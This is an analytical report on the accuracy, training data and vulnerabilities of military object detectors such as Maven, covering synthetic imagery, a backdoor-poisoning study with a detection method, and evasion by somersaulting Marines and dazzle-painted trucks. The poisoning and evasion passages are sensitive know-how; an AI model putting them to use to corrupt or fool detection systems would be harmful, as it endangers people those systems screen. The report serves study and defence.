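### What Maven's accuracy figures show

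Maven provides more evidence, though most of it reached the public through journalists. The most cited comparison between Maven and soldiers comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article that relays the figures, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the Bloomberg report, refers to "objects" instead of tanks and adds that the training data emphasised deserts. Air Force Times gives a figure below 30 per cent for bad weather and extends it to poor visibility in general.

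These summaries omit the number of images, how long the soldiers had to look, and whether false alarms counted against either side. If 60 per cent is a recall, Maven missed 40 tanks in every 100 and the soldiers missed 16. If it is the share of Maven's reports that were right, it doesn't measure how many tanks Maven missed. The comparison also leaves out speed, and the software can search far more ground than an analyst can. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had long found it hard to compare the software with humans because it lacked a baseline for human performance.

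*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models with success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson said in The Wire China that accuracy had fallen to 30 per cent or less, but she did not give a starting figure, so the 70 per cent relies on the review's account of her book. She also said that the objects were different in the Philippines, so the jungle may not explain the whole drop.

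The Ukraine case is better evidence that the training data were the cause, because the Americans changed the data and the results changed too. Models from earlier theatres failed on tanks and in snow, and their detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The team then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the models. Manson says the scores "started to come back up", but does not say how far. The retraining came after the invasion had begun, when the Americans already needed the models to work.

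Early reports of success need the same caution. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East in late 2017. In Somalia, where the team also deployed models that year, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to Manson's book, as cited in Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Both figures may be right, because the places and probably the measures were different.

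In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson also said that the Somalia models assessed each frame of video separately. They would detect an object in one frame but not the next, so the markings flickered. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

False alarms continued for years. According to a review of Manson's book, the software labelled clouds as school buses and, in Afghanistan, trees as people. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, the share of reports that are correct depends on how many real targets there are. An area of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false alarms. If it also held 1,000 real targets and the software found them all, half the reports would be correct, but with only ten real targets, about 1 per cent would be.

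Maven has found people whom human screeners had missed, including one hiding in bushes during a live raid. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. These cases show that the software can find people under some conditions, but they can't be used to estimate its recall, because people remember striking successes and nobody has published the number of similar scenes in which it found no one.

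All these numbers describe Maven's recognition models, which are only one of the sources that feed the wider platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* makes that distinction and reports that the platform has improved dramatically since 2023 and 2024, but it gives no new accuracy figure for the models. The 60 per cent figure may therefore be out of date, though no newer figure is public.

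### Person detectors in unfamiliar scenes

Civilian researchers have studied the detection of people more, mainly because carmakers need to detect pedestrians. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) found that detectors that did well when trained and tested on the same dataset did poorly on other datasets. A general object detector without adjustments for pedestrians handled the change of dataset better, possibly because the specialised designs fitted one dataset too closely. Training on larger and more varied collections of images helped.

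All of these datasets show people, and many show them on city streets. The datasets probably differ from one another much less than street images differ from drone images of a battlefield.

Detectors also perform worse on some groups of people than on others. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that detectors performed worse on pedestrians with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor partly blocked views explained the gap. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed a larger share of children than of adults.

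Training data may not fully explain why detectors miss children more often. At the same distance, a child 1.1 metres tall covers only about 42 per cent as many pixels as a 1.7-metre adult with the same proportions, so a detector would be more likely to miss the child even if its training images included plenty of children. Whatever the cause, a force that used such a detector to count civilians before a strike would miss a larger share of children than of adults. The result for skin colour is less likely to carry over to military detectors, because a thermal camera records heat instead of colour and a distant drone's camera captures mostly clothing.

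Posture and viewpoint should matter too. Images taken from a car show nearly everyone upright and from the side. Seen from above, a person lying flat has roughly the same outline as a standing person seen from the side, but the outline can point in any direction. A detector that has learned to expect a head at the top may therefore miss a body lying across the picture. Developers can rotate their training images to cover some of these cases, but rotation won't show what a person looks like curled up, half buried or under a blanket.

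None of the Maven figures separates people standing from people lying down, and most don't separate people from vehicles. Wounded people are among the most likely to be lying down, and no published figure shows how often Maven's models would find them.

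## Where military training data come from and what can go wrong with them

Carmakers can fill gaps in a detector's training data by sending cars with cameras round more cities. Military developers often can't get the images they need, so they use public photographs, synthetic images and models that others have already trained. These substitutes help, but they introduce their own errors and give adversaries a chance to tamper with what the detector learns.

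### Why suitable images are scarce

Armies need pictures of events that are rarely photographed, such as an enemy launcher leaving its shelter or a wounded man crawling along a ditch. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) point out that militaries often restrict access to operational images and that public sources offer little variety. Their own dataset, gathered from the web at TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the AutoDetect study, has only 959 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. Pictures of camouflaged vehicles are even harder to find. Another TNO team, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), could assemble only 303 test pictures of them, covering seven of 15 types, for *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*.

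Radar needs even more images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) explains that a vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing direction, the sensor, the ground and the vehicle's own movable parts. One image for every half degree around a vehicle comes to 720 images. Covering ten vehicles from three viewing heights would take 21,600, not counting images with a turret turned, a hatch open or a fuel tank removed. MSTAR, a public collection of real measurements that researchers still use, has 3,671 training images of ten vehicles, all from the same downward angle.

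Then somebody has to label the images. At ten seconds per frame, labelling five million frames would take one person nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Difficult frames take longer and need an expert who can tell a T-62 tank from a T-72.

Annotators also miss people who are well hidden, and each omission trains the detector to treat similar people as background. Adding footage with the same omissions would reinforce the error.

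Even good images go out of date. If a crew welds a cage over its tank to stop drones, the tank's outline no longer matches older pictures.

### What Ukraine's battlefield video has changed

Because of the war, Ukraine has combat footage on a scale that few other countries can match. It had collected millions of hours of drone video by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just become defence minister, promised a system that would let allies train their software on Ukrainian data. He called the data one of the country's "cards" in dealing with other states.

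RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) reports that the Cabinet of Ministers then adopted a resolution to start the scheme. Fedorov announced it on 12 March and said the collection included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The title of Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* suggests how quickly the collection grows.

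*Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in September, Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British defence companies train models on its five million annotated frames through a platform called Avengers Labs. The data stay inside Ukraine's protected system. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the companies want the data to develop AI drones.

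In June, a military training dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, according to Zavadska (2026) in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will train models on the footage.

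Russia is building something similar. Its defence ministry has announced a platform that gives drone developers access to combat data, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), published by the state outlet Sputnik. The ministry claims that more than 40 organisations have joined.

These totals are easy to misread because some count hours of video and others count labelled frames. At 25 frames a second, 500,000 hours of video contain 45 billion frames, 9,000 times the number of annotated frames on Ukraine's platform. Labelling one frame for each second of that video would take a single full-time annotator about 2,500 years at ten seconds a frame. Ukraine and its allies therefore have plenty of video, but labels are now scarcer.

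The footage also comes from one war. It should help a detector find Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields, but a detector used in a jungle or a desert would still face a distribution shift. Drone crews mostly film what they are looking for, so the collection probably contains many vehicles on roads and few people who hid successfully.

Companies that use the locked platform can't take the files away, so they may find it harder to check the labels with their own tools, and they have to rely more on the platform's checks. Ukraine has good reasons to keep the files there, since the images could reveal its positions and methods. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, describe the data as strategic leverage, which Kyiv would lose if copies circulated freely.

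### Simulated and generated pictures

Developers can simulate images of things they can't photograph. They place a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual scene, and a program draws it from many angles and distances and in different light. Because the scene already records the vehicle's position, the program can label each image automatically, which saves ten seconds of human work per frame.

The newer method uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that developers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written description. It can also edit an existing photograph, for example by adding snow without changing the rest. The method needs no 3D model, but general-purpose diffusion models are trained on few pictures of military vehicles and often get the details wrong.

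Detectors that learn only from artificial pictures tend to do badly on real ones. Researchers call this the synthetic-to-real gap, a kind of distribution shift. Artificial pictures differ from photographs in their lighting, sensor noise and clutter. According to a study that Hofmeijer and colleagues cite, they also vary less in fine detail, probably because their textures are more limited. A detector can learn to rely on such flaws. If the simulator draws vehicles with slightly sharper edges than the ground, for example, the detector may learn to identify vehicles partly by their sharp edges.

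Fokkinga and colleagues measured this gap. They took a detector pre-trained on large collections of ordinary pictures and trained it further to recognise their 15 types of vehicle. Further training on 2,250 simulated pictures alone gave a mAP of 26.6 on real photographs, while training on 120 real photographs, eight of each type, gave 62.9. They then tried various mixtures of training pictures, using a diffusion model they had adapted to each vehicle with the same few photographs.

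| Training pictures | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Artificial pictures helped most when real photographs were scarce. With eight photographs of each vehicle type, adding simulated pictures raised the score by 14.9 points, and adding generated ones raised it by 8.0. With 24 photographs of each type, the gains were only 4.8 and 2.8 points. Increasing the number of photographs from eight to 24 per type, without any artificial pictures, raised the score by 20.2 points, more than adding artificial pictures to the original eight did.

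The diffusion model also had trouble following instructions about viewpoint. When the researchers asked for a vehicle half hidden behind boulders and seen from a front corner, it tended to produce a frontal or slightly angled view instead. This is a serious weakness because real collections lack half-hidden objects and odd angles. The team corrected it by giving the diffusion model outlines from 3D vehicle models to follow, which meant they needed 3D models again. The outlines raised the score for all three sources to 82.7 with eight photographs per type, but made little difference with 24.

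It isn't clear why a few real photographs help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the photographs correct shortcuts the detector learned from flaws in the artificial pictures. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real pictures differ from those trained on artificial ones mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. If so, the detector could keep most of what it learned about edges and textures, and a few photographs might be enough to change how it combines them.

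Simulation alone has worked better for radar. Camus and colleagues trained models on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles and tested them on the real measurements. They used two simulators with the same 3D models, which they had downloaded from the internet. One simulator gave an accuracy of 80.6 per cent and the other 86.4 per cent, even though both relied on similar physics. Training on both sets of images raised the accuracy to 87.9 per cent. The most common serious error was mistaking the T-72 tank for the similar T-62, which happened in about a fifth of the T-72 images.

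In a follow-up study, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) used a single graphics card to simulate 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes. They then made 30 versions of each image with different ground surfaces, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground. Leaving out this variation could reduce accuracy by more than 4 per cent. Training on all 648,000 images gave 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 per cent for the original set, which was a thirtieth of the size.

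These results don't contradict the TNO ones, because the radar task was easier in that the software didn't have to find a vehicle in a wide scene. Each MSTAR image already contains one, and the software only has to identify which of ten types it is. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes both simulators, although they report similar results from a blind test on other radar data.

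Their 2025 paper also describes how much a favourable test can overstate the value of simulated images. Another group had reached almost 95 per cent accuracy on a dataset whose simulated images closely matched the real vehicles and showed them from a limited range of directions. In a slightly less favourable scenario, accuracy dropped to 66 per cent.

### Adding camouflage to training pictures

Stein and colleagues tested whether edited pictures could prepare a detector for camouflaged vehicles. Their 360 real training photographs, 24 for each of 15 vehicle types, showed no camouflage. The detector had already been trained on four large public datasets, so the photographs were needed only to adapt it to military vehicles.

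The test pictures came from the web and showed seven of the vehicle types, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks. There were 93 pictures with foliage camouflage, 141 with netting and 69 with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. For comparison, the team had 190 pictures of the same types without camouflage. The detector scored a mAP of 86.6 on the plain vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones.

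The researchers then gave the training photographs to Qwen Image Edit, a diffusion model, with written instructions to add branches, nets or other coverings and leave the vehicle and scene unchanged. This produced 1,080 edited pictures. They mixed these with the originals, repeating the originals so that they made up three quarters of the training pictures. The detector never saw a real camouflaged vehicle in training, yet its score on the camouflaged test pictures rose to 69.9. That recovers about 44 per cent of the loss:

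(69.9 − 56.8) / (86.6 − 56.8) = 13.1 / 29.8 = 0.44

The team also tried a second editing model, Flux, and a crude alternative that drew black bars across the photographs. The table gives each method's mAP, averaged over three training runs.

| Pictures added to training | Plain | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
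| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen edits after extra training | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

The black bars recovered about a fifth of the loss even though no real vehicle looks like that, so part of the benefit comes from making the detector recognise vehicles from whatever parts remain visible. Realistic foliage helped much more, beating the bars by 15.6 points on the foliage pictures. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which variety mattered more than realism, but those studies dealt with the gap between artificial and real pictures, whereas TNO edited real photographs and changed mainly what covered the vehicles.

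The method failed on multi-spectral camouflage. Edits from both models lowered the score, probably because the models had seen little of this camouflage and drew it badly. The drop with Qwen was about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may be partly chance, but there was certainly no gain. The researchers then trained Qwen further on 14 pairs of pictures, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the camouflage. This raised the multi-spectral score to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited pictures made up half of the training set. However, the larger share of edits reduced the score across all types of camouflage to 64.9. An army might accept that loss if it knew which type to expect.

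Training on edited pictures alone was worse. With Qwen's edits, the detector scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, slightly below its starting score. With Flux's edits, it scored 30.0. The researchers think the detector had learned from flaws in the Flux pictures that real photographs don't have. About a tenth of the edited pictures had obvious faults, such as a missing gun barrel, but removing those pictures had no meaningful effect.

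The experiment provides little evidence about missed detections, because most of the test pictures were ground-level close-ups and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible under their camouflage. The main difficulty was telling the vehicles apart, since six of the seven types have a hull, tracks, a turret and a gun. The fall to 56.8 therefore mostly reflects vehicles that the detector found but misidentified. A drone looking for a netted tank at 1,000 metres may not detect it at all. The experiment also included no people, and a person under a net may be much less visible than a tank.

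The score of 69.9 may be slightly too high, for two reasons. The researchers tried several mixtures of real and edited pictures and highlighted the one that did best on the camouflaged test pictures, so they used the same pictures to choose the mixture and to score it. They also asked for the same kinds of camouflage as the test contained, whereas an opponent could use a covering that nobody thought to include in the instructions. On the other hand, the score might have been higher if the team had chosen which version of each detector to keep by its results on camouflaged vehicles instead of plain ones.

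### How tampered data can plant a hidden trigger

Both TNO vehicle studies used photographs from the web and detectors that others had pre-trained on public data. Much of a military detector can therefore come from outside sources, though nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the material in these studies. Liezenga and colleagues say that building a military detector without public datasets or pre-trained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

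In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model makes an error of the attacker's choosing. The attacker must be able to influence training, which isn't necessary when designing a printed pattern to fool a finished detector. The attacker might publish a poisoned dataset that looks useful, alter one that many developers download, or release a model pre-trained on poisoned images.

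The simplest kind of poisoning gives many images the wrong labels. This makes the detector less accurate overall, so ordinary tests should reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because it makes the detector fail only when a particular trigger is in view. Suppose an attacker adds a small coloured square to some training images of tanks and changes their labels to "civilian car". The detector learns to associate the square with that label. It still recognises tanks without the square, and the developers' test images don't contain the square, so the tests don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker can later attach printed squares to real tanks so that the detector labels them as civilian cars.

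Anyone who looks at the image can spot a changed label, such as a tank marked as a car. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels correct and makes only slight changes to the images. This attack is more difficult to carry out, but an inspector is much less likely to notice it.

An attacker also has more options against a detector than against a program that only classifies whole images. The trigger could change an object's class, move its box, add many false boxes or make the object disappear from the output. Making people disappear would be the most dangerous for a system that has to detect them before it can protect them.

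### What the AutoDetect study tested

Liezenga and colleagues tested BadDet, a published backdoor attack, on detectors of military vehicles. They used the version that changes an object's class, so the study doesn't show whether poisoning can make a detector miss objects entirely. They collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a trigger to some training images and relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks. Then they trained two common detectors and counted how often the trigger produced the wrong class in test images.

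The table gives the range of results for triggers of different sizes. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Here it measures how well the detector still works on clean images.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86 | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75 | 35–52% |
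| YOLOv10 | none | 95 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92 | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86 | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77 | 37–50% |

The attack worked about half the time at best, and only after the researchers had poisoned 40 per cent of the training images. By then the detector performed so much worse on clean images that its developers would probably have noticed. The original BadDet study reported a higher success rate on everyday photographs, up to 76 per cent with 30 per cent of the images poisoned.

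The trigger may not have caused most of these errors. The poisoned detectors also labelled many objects in clean images as military trucks, often at a similar or higher rate than in images with the trigger, as one would expect if the wrong labels had made the detectors less accurate with or without it. A working backdoor would change the label when the trigger appeared and leave clean images almost unaffected, but this attack did neither reliably.

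Poisoning 40 per cent of a large dataset would also be hard. In a set of 360 photographs, that is 144 images, which an attacker might supply through one contaminated source, but in Ukraine's five million frames it is two million. An attacker with access to that many labels could do plenty of damage without a trigger.

These results make this particular attack look impractical, but they don't rule out better ones. The researchers point out that stealthier attacks on image classifiers, including clean-label ones, need far fewer poisoned images. Adapting those attacks to detectors would make the risk much greater. The researchers also added their triggers to the images digitally, so it is unclear how well a printed trigger on a real vehicle would work.

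In the second half of the study, the researchers looked for ways to detect poisoned images before training. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Four methods that factories use to spot defective products did badly. Three scored about 0.5 on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and the fourth, PaDiM, scored 0.64 there and 0.54 on the military images. These methods are designed for normal pictures that look much the same, such as pictures of one product on a conveyor belt. PAD, a method designed to locate adversarial patches, scored 0.90 on the military images but only 0.63 on MS COCO. It was also so slow that the researchers ran it on just a tenth of that collection.

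Their own method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the error in each small area of the rebuilt image and takes the largest. If that error is unusually large compared with those from a set of clean images, AutoDetect flags the image for inspection.

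AutoDetect scored 0.94 on the military images and 0.97 on two public collections, MS COCO and VOC2007. TRACE, a recent method, scored slightly lower on the public collections in its own developers' tests, at 0.92 and 0.94. TRACE also needs access to the trained detector, whereas AutoDetect needs only the images.

Half of the images in the tests were poisoned. Real datasets should contain far fewer, which makes the flags less reliable. Suppose 1,000 images in a collection of 100,000 are poisoned, and the method catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 950 poisoned images and 4,950 clean ones, so only about one in six flagged images is poisoned. The method would still be useful, because inspecting 5,900 images is much less work than inspecting all 100,000.

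The method also misses some kinds of poisoning. It detected high-contrast triggers well, a picture of a banana less well, and the smallest triggers barely at all. The researchers doubt that such small triggers could do much harm, but in their own attack tests the smallest one had the highest success rate against YOLOv10 at 30 per cent poisoning. They also expect the method to fail against poisoning that doesn't use a patch, which would include wrong labels and most clean-label attacks. They didn't train a detector on the data left after removing the flagged images, so the study doesn't show that AutoDetect prevents the damage.

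AutoDetect also depends on trusted data. It needed 99 clean military images for comparison, which a person could check by hand, and its autoencoder was trained on a public dataset. It can only examine images that the developer has. If a pre-trained model already contains the backdoor, the developer may not have the poisoned images, in which case scanning the developer's own 360 photographs won't find them.

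## Hiding by looking unlike the training examples

An adversary who cannot tamper with the training data can still exploit its gaps by making a person or object look unlike the training images, so that the detector misses it. The adversary doesn't need access to the detector or any computation against it, only a guess about what the developers photographed. If they photographed people walking and trucks painted green, the detector may give someone rolling along the ground, or a truck covered in white stripes, a score below the confidence threshold.

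An unfamiliar image does not always get a low score. The toy detector scored the black rock on snow 0.95 as a person, though the rock was unlike anything in its training images. A crew that paints its truck can't predict the score by looking at the truck, and can't measure it without the enemy's detector.

People can also look unfamiliar without meaning to. A civilian bent double under a rolled-up mattress may look as unlike the training images as a soldier in disguise, so a detector that misses the soldier may also miss the civilian.

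### Camouflage, decoys and computed patterns

Several other ways of deceiving a detector are easy to confuse with this one. The table compares five disguises.

| Disguise | Would a human see through it? | Computed against a model? | Intended error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage suit | Often not, from a distance | No | Miss |
| Cardboard box over a person | Yes, once the box moves | No | Miss |
| Zebra-striped truck | Yes | No | Miss |
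| Inflatable tank | Close up, but often not from a distance | No | False alarm |
| Computed shirt design | Yes | Yes | Usually a miss |

A camouflage suit matches the ground behind the person wearing it. This weakens the person's outline in the image, so both humans and detectors are worse at spotting them. More training helps only up to a point, because no model can recover an outline that the camera didn't record. With the striped truck, every edge is in the image and a human sees a truck at once. If the detector misses it, the problem is what the detector learned, which new training images can correct.

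Many disguises both hide the target and make it look unlike the training examples. A net covers parts of a tank and also gives it a texture that the detector may never have seen. In TNO's experiment on camouflaged vehicles, training on edited pictures recovered about 44 per cent of the lost score, although the vehicles in the test pictures were no easier to see. At least that much of the loss therefore seems to have come from unfamiliarity.

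An inflatable tank works as a decoy because it does look like the training images. Training a detector on more pictures of real tanks won't stop it from reporting the decoy as a tank. Russia has used inflatable tanks, aircraft and missile launchers since the start of its invasion of Ukraine, and from far enough away they can pass for real ones, according to GeekWeek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony*. Ukraine makes mock-ups of howitzers and rocket launchers. An American unit used inflatable tanks to deceive human observers in the Second World War.

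Decoys can imitate people too. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes photographs from November of pickup trucks carrying dummies in uniforms and helmets, next to fake machine guns. The dummies imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. They are probably meant to attract drones with machine vision, but there is no reliable data on whether they do. According to The Moscow Times, the Russian channel that reported them also said it was hard to tell how well they worked.

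The computed shirt design is as conspicuous as the stripes, but a program produced it by repeatedly testing designs on a detector, so its maker knows that it affects at least one model. An Economist article, which Infobae republished in Spanish, blurs this difference by discussing the striped trucks alongside a plastic turtle from 2017 whose shell pattern made software classify it as a rifle. The turtle's success is poor evidence that the stripes work, because researchers designed its pattern to exploit the software and nothing suggests that anyone computed the Russian stripes.

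### The Marines' test

The best-known case of people hiding this way comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology in the United States, was developing a system under its Squad X programme to detect people approaching an infantry squad.

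For six days, a group of Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, the developers set up a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot without being detected. Eight tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, recalled hearing them giggle the whole time. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. The account doesn't say what the other three did.

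According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect people walking and very little else. The somersaults fit this explanation best, because a somersaulting Marine is in full view and only his posture and movement are unusual. The box and the tree also covered most of the body, so the sensor may have recorded little that was recognisably human. A guard would probably still have noticed, since boxes and fir trees don't normally cross a field. To match the guard, the system would need training examples of moving boxes, or a rule to report anything that moves.

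Root said that a tank looks like a tank even when it is moving, but a person walking looks different from one who is standing or carrying a weapon. Training examples from six days of walking would cover only a small part of the ways a person can look.

The story is an anecdote that leaves out most of what a test report would contain. It gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally on the same day. If the system missed some of them too, the disguises explain less of the result. The story also doesn't name the sensor or the confidence threshold. The Marines had spent six days with the system, which an enemy would not normally get to do.

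Eight successes out of eight is also less conclusive than it sounds. If each attempt had a 69 per cent chance of success, all eight would succeed about one time in 20:

0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05

Two Marines shared a box and two others may have somersaulted together, so there may have been only six separate attempts. In that case, a success rate of 61 per cent would give the same odds. Even these lower rates would be terrible for a system meant to protect a squad.

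The test used an older system, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023. Somersaults alone might not defeat a detector now if it was first trained on a very large collection of pictures, which probably included people crouching, climbing and doing gymnastics. Scharre's broader point, that there will always be unusual cases and that an opponent will look for them, applies to newer systems too, but the test can't show how often an opponent would find one.

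### Russia's striped trucks

On 30 May 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a photograph of a Russian KamAZ army truck with black-and-white stripes, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. More photographs soon followed. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one with fairly straight stripes like a zebra's and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of each truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres.

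Ukraine was attacking Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, so their crews had good reason to try something new. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a Telegraph report. The same article says the Hornet drones used in this campaign were trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment.

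The paint resembles dazzle camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to protect ships from submarines. Submarine crews estimated a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts. Bold shapes made those estimates harder without hiding the ship, as the analyst Lauren Kahn explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. Defense Express objected that dazzle only made sense for large ships at long distances, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. But the truck crews more likely want to stop software from recognising a truck than to make drones misjudge its speed and heading, so the history of naval gunnery has little bearing on whether the paint works.

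Two academics told RFE/RL that the idea could work. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said dazzle patterns will certainly affect a detector's performance if they are missing from its training images. Dark green paint and the letter Z, which Russia puts on many of its vehicles, are likely cues for the detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint moves the trucks outside the training distribution and may be more effective than many people realise.

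De Cubber also pointed out that developers keep military detectors narrow on purpose, so that a model trained on military buses doesn't apply the same label to school buses. A detector that reported every truck regardless of its paint would find the striped ones, but it would also report civilian trucks on the same roads.

Neither academic reported a test. Their argument is strongest if the Ukrainian detectors rely heavily on colour and texture, and outsiders don't know whether they do. A model that relies mainly on the shape of the cab and the position of the wheels might lose very little accuracy.

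Others dismissed the paint, also without giving figures. A Russian military blogger thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms, though he added that this could only be confirmed in combat. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said it would not prevent strikes in any way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk would want Russian crews to believe this even if it were false. His claim was also about strikes in general, many of which involve a human pilot who can see the stripes.

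Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russia kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but its spokesman would not comment on specifics. A Brave1 spokesman claimed in the Economist article that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia.

There is no published evidence that the paint has saved trucks, but videos of burning striped trucks wouldn't prove that it had failed. Suppose drones fly past 100 plain trucks and 100 striped ones, and their software detects 80 plain trucks and 40 striped ones. The paint would have halved the detections, but Ukraine could still publish 40 videos of striped trucks on fire. Measuring the effect would require counting the trucks that the drones passed without attacking, and recording whether a pilot or the software found each truck they attacked.

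The paint's effect may also depend on the stage of the flight. Newdick assumes that the paint is meant to prevent detection while a drone searches by itself, but the Russian blogger described the Hornet as using AI in the last phase of its flight. If an operator has already selected the truck by then, bold stripes might even make the truck easier for the tracker to follow.

The closest thing to official support for the idea concerns aircraft. In 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave no figures and didn't name the models.

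### Disguises reported since July 2026

The practice has spread, though the newer reports contain no better evidence that it works. The Economist reported in July that some Russian drones also had dazzle patterns, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors. By mid-August, a Russian cargo ship, the Mechta S, had been photographed in Istanbul with a dazzle pattern. UNIAN describes the pattern as an apparent attempt to confuse drones that use AI, and quotes Russian commentators who expected little from it.

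Later in the summer, Petro Andriushchenko, who runs a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, reported that Russia was painting military trucks orange instead of blue. He didn't know whether this was meant to confuse AI or whether the blue paint had run out. OBOZ.UA points out that both colours are typical of roadworks vehicles, tankers and municipal trucks. A drone operator might therefore mistake an orange army truck for a civilian one and let it pass, or lose time checking.

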